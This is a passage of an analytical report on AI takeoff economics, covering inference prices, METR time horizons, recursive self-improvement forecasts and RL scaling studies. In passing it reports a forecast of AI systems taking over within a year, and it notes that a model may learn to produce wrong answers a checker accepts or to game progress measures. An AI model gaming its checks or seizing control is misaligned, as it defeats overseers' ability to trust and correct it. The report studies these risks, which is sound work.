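OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared the two and found that Luna scored higher on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. On a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Someone who needed the tested coding skills could have paid much less by using Luna, but a long project that depends on remembering earlier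 material might still have needed the flagship.

### Whether AI agents cost more per hour

Ord's critics also doubt that the frontier cost of AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, is rising at all relative to what a person would charge for the same work. Both sides rely on METR's time horizons.

To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is the time a human expert would need, not how long the model worked, and it doesn't include the cost of running the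 model. METR normally lets a model use enough tokens for its success rate to level off. In another July note, METR (2026) acknowledged that leaving the budget open matters more when an agent is still improving as its cost approaches a person's wages.

Ord wanted to add the price. METR's total spending on each model was no use for this, because METR sometimes spends many times more than the model needs. He turned instead to a METR chart of the time horizon that each model reaches at different limits on spending per task, and calculated:

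hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon reached at that limit

If a $20 limit gives a model a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10. On the chart, a model's horizon at first grows faster than the spending limit, so the hourly cost falls. Then the horizon levels off and the hourly cost rises. Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost on each curve and called it the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

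At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near saturation. Grok 4, for example, cost $13 an hour when its curve levelled off. At both points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflected spending that couldn't continue. By February 2026, in the Tremlett and Ord discussion, he called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

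*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) argued that a rising bill could mean that agents are doing larger tasks. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32. The bill is eight times higher, but so is the bill for a person paid $120 an hour, and each model costs about 3% of what the person would for the same task. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts used invented data. In the comments, Ord accepted one of Greenblatt's criticisms of the METR curves, that they show how well an agent does when it is cut off early, which can be well short of the best it could do on that budget.

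A comment under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* linked to a fuller analysis of METR's data, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. For tasks that each model completed near its time horizon, the analysis divided the estimated token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Recent models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share hadn't risen as their time horizons grew. Counting failed attempts raised the share for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

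The analysis then tested how much progress depends on heavy spending by counting a success only if the run cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. The time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits from 1/4 down to 1/32. If developers had extended the horizon mainly by spending a larger share of a person's wage, the tightest limit should have slowed the trend considerably.

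The two results differ mostly because Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon, while the later analysis used what models spent on each task. GPT-5 spent a median of $1.29 on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed, but its time horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on much longer tasks help raise it, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. In effect, Ord's method divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Applying a version of his method to the later analysis's data gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful tasks near the horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend or hide a real one.

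Their data also differed. Ord's chart covered fewer and older models, and it used o1's unusually high costs to price o3 and GPT-5. The later analysis had only the total number of tokens in each run, so it approximated costs using an even split between input and output tokens, which have different prices. A few tasks with exact recorded costs suggested that this split was reasonable.

The later analysis has the better evidence on the trend. The 3% figure is less certain, because at any given task length models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks. It also excludes the cost of failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of identifying the failures.

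Failures raise an agent's costs more on longer tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines inference prices with Ord's idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. If one attempt costs 3% of the human price, the agent is cheaper than a person as long as it needs fewer than about 33 attempts per success. It meets that condition on tasks of up to about five half-lives, or ten hours if the half-life is two hours. Making inference ten times cheaper extends the limit to about 17 hours, while doubling the half-life instead extends it to 20.

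Stakenborg concluded that lower prices alone cannot change this limit much. The model is simple and assumes that failures on long tasks cost as much as complete attempts. But it shows a weakness in arguments from price, because on long jobs a small gain in reliability can be worth more than a large discount.

Cheaper tokens also save little on work whose main cost is something else. METR set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents beat this rate only up to total budgets of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments on chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have left most of the cost in place, though METR thought its setup was wasteful.

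### Prices in the second half of 2026

Prices since mid-2026 have generally fallen, sometimes very fast, though few of the newer price series hold capability constant. OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Luna then cost 4% as much per token as GPT-5.5, which was only a few months old. Without the cut, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro would have appeared as better value on OpenAI's own chart, so competition probably played a part. In September, Martindale (2026, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*) put mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost.

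Cheaper models also match a new flagship soon after its release. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In August, SemiAnalysis found that open models took half as long to catch up with each generation as with the one before. Both results rest on benchmarks, so Epoch AI's caveat about brittle models also applies.

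*Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average marketplace price, weighted by use, fell 39% in a month. Much of that fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no model changes its price. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 374 paid models on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 83% kept the same price all month. The others had 252 price changes, of which 129 were cuts and 123 were rises. An ability usually gets cheaper because someone releases a new model that can do the same work for less.

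Some prices have gone up. Google scheduled its Gemini 4 prices to double on 1 December, to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese list of official price changes. Chip rental prices rose in November. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory had already risen about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* forecasts little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028. Memory makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so better hardware could contribute less to falling costs for a while.

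### How long an ability would stay too expensive

If fixed-capability cost falls by a steady factor each year, the delay before a system costs no more than a person is:

years of delay = log(initial cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table gives the delay in months for Epoch AI's range, and for a slower case in which only algorithms improve.

| Initial cost compared with a person | Falling 3.2× a year | Falling 5× a year | Falling 10× a year |
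|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 times | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 times | 47 | 34 | 24 |

If a human-level system cost $200 an hour and a person charged $100, the system would become competitive in four to seven months. The delay would be long only if the first such systems cost many times more than people, and there is little sign of that so far in METR's tasks.

Even when the system costs no more than human labor, there may not be enough chips for everyone who wants to use it. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If algorithms also cut the compute needed for a fixed task 3.2 times a year, the same share of the world's chips could run about eight times as many copies each year. Going from ten thousand copies to a million would then take a little over two years. Other uses will compete for those chips.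 OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that its weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year, and that by the end most of it came from agents.

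## The case that AI-run research outruns compute costs, and its critics

Prices for AI have fallen largely because people found better ways to train and run models. On the third view of takeoff, AI systems will take over that work and do it faster than people can. An ability that at first required costly reasoning could then become cheap within months, and scarce chips would slow progress much less than Ord expects.

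### Turning running costs into training costs

A developer can amplify a model by letting it work longer or by choosing the best of many attempts, and then use distillation to train the next model to give the better answers directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model, which is a better starting point.

In a hypothetical example, one attempt at a problem costs $1, and the best of 100 attempts is much better but costs $100. Making 100 attempts at each of a million problems costs $100 million. If the next model can do as well in one $1 attempt, each later use saves $99, and the spending pays for itself after about a million uses.

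The best-known success of this method is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017. Given a board position, its neural network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the system ran 1,600 simulations to explore the continuations that the network rated as promising. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and after each batch of games DeepMind's program trained the network to match the move probabilities from the search and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then guided the search in later games.

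AlphaGo Zero started from random play and played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had needed 176 chips and a full search to play at that level. Training had therefore enabled the network to nearly match the earlier system's compute-heavy search with a single evaluation of the board. Search still added about 2,100 points to the new system's rating, so its best play still required more compute.

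A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, without error and with almost no compute. Where answers are hard to check, the loop needs a reliable way to recognize the better ones. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's attempts are right, about 68% of the accepted answers are right. On harder problems, where only 1% of attempts are right, that share falls to 16%, and the next model would train mostly on mistakes. A model may also learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

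For the loop to continue past one round, the next model must also be able to learn the better answers without the long reasoning behind them, and extra compute must still improve on that model's first attempts. Skills learned on checkable problems must also carry over to other work.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could also save compute by finding better methods. A method that halves the compute needed for a result is worth as much as twice the chips. With RL compute growing fourfold a year, one of Ord's GPT-level steps would take ten years. If better methods also made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, the step would take five and a half years. If AI systems doubled that pace, so that methods improved ninefold a year, it would take just under four.

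This calculation assumes that general improvements in efficiency apply fully to RL. Even if they do, a constant speed-up leaves a delay of years. A fast takeoff requires the speed-up to keep growing as AI systems get better at research.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect this over the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 13 November 2026), he forecast that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

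Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. AI systems struggled with high-school competition problems in 2024, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that these systems could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that a system had solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, so trying thousands of plausible ideas is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

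He gave the example of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas had told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the promise of its central component. A system that methodically combined known ideas might have found it sooner.

Critics questioned whether AI research is so easy to check. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* with several measures of general progress, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The first is objective and takes little compute. The others are harder to game but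 would take much more compute, so good measures don't remove the need for chips.

Wu also objected that models need good data, which people have to supply. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. But the main improvements to public datasets were better filtering and better synthetic data. AI researchers make both kinds of improvement without expertise in other fields, so an AI system that could do their work could improve the data too. The study covered pre-training, so it is weaker evidence about RL, which needs problems with checkable answers.

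### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

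Their group, the AI Futures Project, used several methods:

| What the method extends or models | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
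| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but this gives them only limited support because several of the methods use evidence from Anthropic or what staff say about their own productivity. If METR's estimate is too high, more than one of the dates is too early.

The forecasts have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made only a small change. At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November,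 the speedup the group now infers from METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong. It may have underestimated automation, but the new dates also depend on a model that had just failed a test.

Paul Christiano gave a similar forecast in an interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke for himself. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He thought the risk of AI systems taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and much higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them significantly.

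Christiano wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. A company that stopped halfway through an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe would achieve little if someone had stolen its model or methods. Weak security could therefore leave less time for oversight, even at a company willing to wait.

Others found the new evidence important but less decisive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that small differences in acceleration could change the date substantially. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil thus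 took a fast takeoff seriously but expected a much slower one, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### When better AI pays for its own improvement

AI can speed up research for a while without setting off a takeoff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, because progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

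Their condition multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better methods on AI > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, or roughly the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how much a model can do for a given amount of training compute) with the growth of research effort. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. It measures the effect of better methods on AI with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates a value of 6.5, which means that gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

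With a return of 1, progress can continue at the same rate after that gain only if research effort also rises by about 15%, because the next improvements are harder to find. A model that is one ECI point better must therefore add at least 15% to research effort. A gain of 9% is too small and one of 20% is enough:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

1 × 0.20 × 6.5 = 1.3

In a simple version of the model, where progress is proportional to research effort, each tripling of efficiency cuts the rate of progress by more than a third in the first case and raises it by nearly 40% in the second. In practice, progress could continue in the first case too, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people.

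The 9% gain per ECI point comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). They think the survey figure is very likely too high. Making staff more productive also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs chips as well as labor.

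However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain would be 19% per point, enough to cross the threshold. The paper's evidence suggests the effect is growing.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The paper lists estimates from several groups, and putting each one into the condition gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
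|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate would bring the threshold below 9%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster for the same progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

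The published figures are therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold developers are on. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both contributed to the paper, called their estimates a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

### Whether research labor can replace chips

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI systems might produce ideas faster than a company can run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Economists often describe such a limit with a formula like this one, which here gives labor and compute equal weight:

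research effort = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose a company gets 1,000 times more AI labor but no more chips for experiments. If ρ is 0.5, labor is a fairly good substitute and research effort rises about 266-fold. If ρ is −1, effort doubles, and adding more labor can't raise it further.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. An earlier attempt to estimate it from changes in wages and compute prices was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest that companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Better researchers might get more from each chip by choosing more informative experiments or running them at a smaller scale.

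Small experiments may not be enough, though. Gundlach and others found in a separate 2025 study that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. The paper's appendix shows what an extreme version of this would mean:

capability = (the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute) × training compute

With training compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising quality further, from 10 to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. In this case, AI researchers could invent excellent methods that nobody yet had enough compute to use. But the paper also suggests that people may have found such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Researchers with fixed compute would have more reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

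Better AI can also bring in more money to buy chips, which adds another loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, partly because chips and data centers take time to build.

### Lambert on engineering and ideas

*Lossy self-improvement*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that AI is improving AI but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that researchers at the leading companies see AI transforming their engineering work and expect the rest of research to follow. He agreed that models would be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years and that experiments would become much easier, but he didn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

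Cunningham and colleagues model how gains could run out in this way. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times more efficient cuts total compute by just under half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other part.

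Patel's account of the transformer is the best reply. If past breakthroughs came from combining known ideas and testing them, superhuman engineering would help produce new ideas as well as carry them out. He also points out that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. But one example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how many failed combinations researchers would have had to test. If the number is very large, Lambert's objection becomes a point about the shortage of chips for experiments.

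### Naam on the strength of the loop

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam made a more quantitative argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that ideas were getting harder to find, that maintaining the pace of progress took exponentially more resources, and that better AI might be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration but still expected very rapid progress compared with other technologies.

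Naam used the model from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, in which his estimate corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 from the staff survey. The gap may come from how one measures AI's contribution to research. The paper offers another method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of making them better. Older estimates suggest that a one-point gain in ECI is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. If AI researchers take 10% of the budget, one ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort:

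1 × 0.015 × 6.5 ≈ 0.1

1 × 0.03 × 6.5 ≈ 0.2

These results match Naam's range. They assume that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which weakens his claim that progress wasn't accelerating. The estimate doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because even a weak loop can speed up research for a time.

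A better reply is that Naam measured the loop while people still did much of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In the calculation above, automation would strengthen the loop by raising the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers rather than on people and experiments. Under the most favorable assumption about a better model's value, that share would have to pass about half before acceleration sustained itself. Under the least favorable, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall just short.

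## What controlled experiments show about scaling reinforcement learning

Ord had to use charts with no numbers on their compute axes to estimate how RL scales. Several research groups have published RL experiments that report the compute used. Their budgets are far smaller than a leading developer's, but they can change one part of training at a time. Their results help show whether RL is inherently inefficient or early methods were just poor. If the methods were the main problem, people or AI systems could improve them without buying more chips.

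### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Researchers at Meta and several universities ran the largest of these studies, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 math problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. Its average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

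pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the steepness of the curve.

If B is 1, a run that has reached the midpoint has made 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, of its possible gain. With ten times that compute, it has made 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 91%. A higher B fits the same rise into a narrower range of compute:

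| RL compute | Share of possible gain if B = 1 | Share of possible gain if B = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the midpoint | 9% | 1% |
| The midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the midpoint | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times the midpoint | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The researchers measured a B of about 1.9 in their standard math runs. When they trained a model on math and programming together, B was 1.09 for the programming problems.

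The researchers combined their best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it once for 100,000 chip-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest part, closely predicted the second half. This was a fairly easy test, because the fitted values imply that the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by halfway and 98% by the end. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% from the same data, while the actual run leveled off near 65%. The S-shaped curve also passed a harder test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, where a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

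### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

A better training method can raise the performance ceiling, or it can be more efficient and approach the same ceiling with less compute. Efficiency matters most in a small run, but in a very large run the method with the higher ceiling eventually performs better, even if it improves slowly at first.

In ScaleRL, switching the model's last layer to more precise 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some chips generate the attempts while others update the model. Because the two groups run different software, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm compares those probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort what the model learns.

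Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model also raised it:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint, in chip-hours | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

These values imply that after 10,000 chip-hours, the standard run had made 93% of its possible gain, while the run with longer attempts had made only 44%. A developer who compared them at that point would have picked the method with the lower ceiling. The larger model was better in both respects, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

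The result for longer attempts fits Ord's view that RL helps largely by teaching models to use more tokens, which users then pay for.

Other choices mostly affected efficiency. These included how the algorithm averages its updates across attempts, how it scales rewards, which problems it repeats and whether it penalizes long answers. The researchers also saved a lot of compute by having the chips generate new attempts continuously, which cut the time the chips spent waiting for updates.

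The two kinds of improvement aren't clearly distinct, though. The researchers also undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each. Most versions reached about the same ceiling, within an error margin of 0.02, and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to the less precise numbers made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the more precise ones still helped Llama 4 Scout. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore shows how much a flaw can limit a weaker recipe. A developer that fixes such a flaw could get a sudden improvement without more compute, but only once per flaw.

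### Whether every run has a ceiling

A study of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters found a different pattern. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family on more than 50,000 math problems. They measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong, and fitted this formula:

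log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction is 20%, an error rate of 50% falls to 40% and then to 32%. With enough compute, the predicted score gets arbitrarily close to perfect.

Larger models had a higher learning efficiency, k, but the benefit of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps. The researchers accurately predicted the largest model's efficiency from that of the smaller models, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

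They also found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting, where a model learns the training problems too specifically. At least in mathematics, a shortage of problems with checkable answers may therefore take longer to limit RL than the number of problems suggests.

The two formulas each fit the data they were based on well, but they predict different results at much higher compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. Over the first 200 training steps, both formulas fit almost equally well. They then continued training to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the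 compute. The math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

A line that looks straight so far may therefore be the middle of an S-shaped curve, and OpenAI's charts can't show how close performance was to its ceiling.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports the same difficulty with models trained to solve chess puzzles. There was enough data to estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model. Before reaching a ceiling, models pre-trained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute (a correlation of 0.84). A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

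On this evidence, the slope of RL scaling varies even within one family of models. A later model with better pre-training could have a steeper slope than o1's chart shows. But the developer also has to pay for that pre-training, so the improvement costs more than the RL alone.

### How to divide an RL budget

The return on RL compute also depends on how a developer spends it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours to study this question with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the total number of attempts:

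compute = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

With 32 problems per batch, a total of 256,000 attempts allows 1,000 updates at 8 attempts per problem, or about 62 updates at 128 attempts per problem. Using more attempts per problem makes each update more reliable but leaves fewer chances to change the model.

As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then leveled off. On easier problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number leveled off at about 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was smaller.

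The average score on hard problems rose faster when the models made more updates on the problems they could already sometimes solve than when they made more attempts at each problem. A hard problem can need many attempts to produce even one success. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 8 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, while 128 have a 72% chance. More attempts did help the models solve a wider range of hard problems, but many of those problems stayed unsolved.

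On the easier problems, extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent. They also reduced interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. With few attempts per problem, the model's pass rate fell to near zero on some problems it had initially solved fairly often.

A developer that kept using 8 attempts per problem would see progress flatten early and might conclude that RL had stopped working, even though more attempts would allow further gains. The trend held for all three models, but the best number of attempts varied with the model and the problems, and it was lower when the training set was small. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number was 256, and using 512 caused overfitting.

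ScaleRL found that the number of attempts per problem had little effect, but it compared only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch size fixed. The *IsoCompute Playbook* tested a much wider range, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Predictable scaling in games

Percentage scores make it hard to separate the limits of RL from the limits of a test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) avoided this problem by using Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum. The researchers trained small agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Both are single-player games, so the researchers had two agents play the same set of levels separately and gave the win on each level to the higher scorer.

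The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. For Starpilot, the formula was:

Elo rating = 241 × log₁₀(compute in FLOP) − 3,186

Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points, enough for the new agent to beat the old one about 80% of the time. In Craftax, the gain was 224 points. The researchers fitted these formulas to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and then tested them on larger ones:

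| Game and compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The predictions were close, considering that the largest runs used 100 times more compute than any run used to fit the formulas. Both of the largest agents were still about 80 points below their predicted ratings, which could be an early sign of flattening, but two results are too few to tell. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on that game's benchmark, compared with a previous record of 20.6%, though it trained on over 30 times more game data than the earlier agent.

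Average game scores were much harder to predict than Elo ratings, especially in Craftax, so predictability depends partly on the measure used. Elo ratings also have a drawback for oversight, because they rank agents relative to each other without measuring what each can do.
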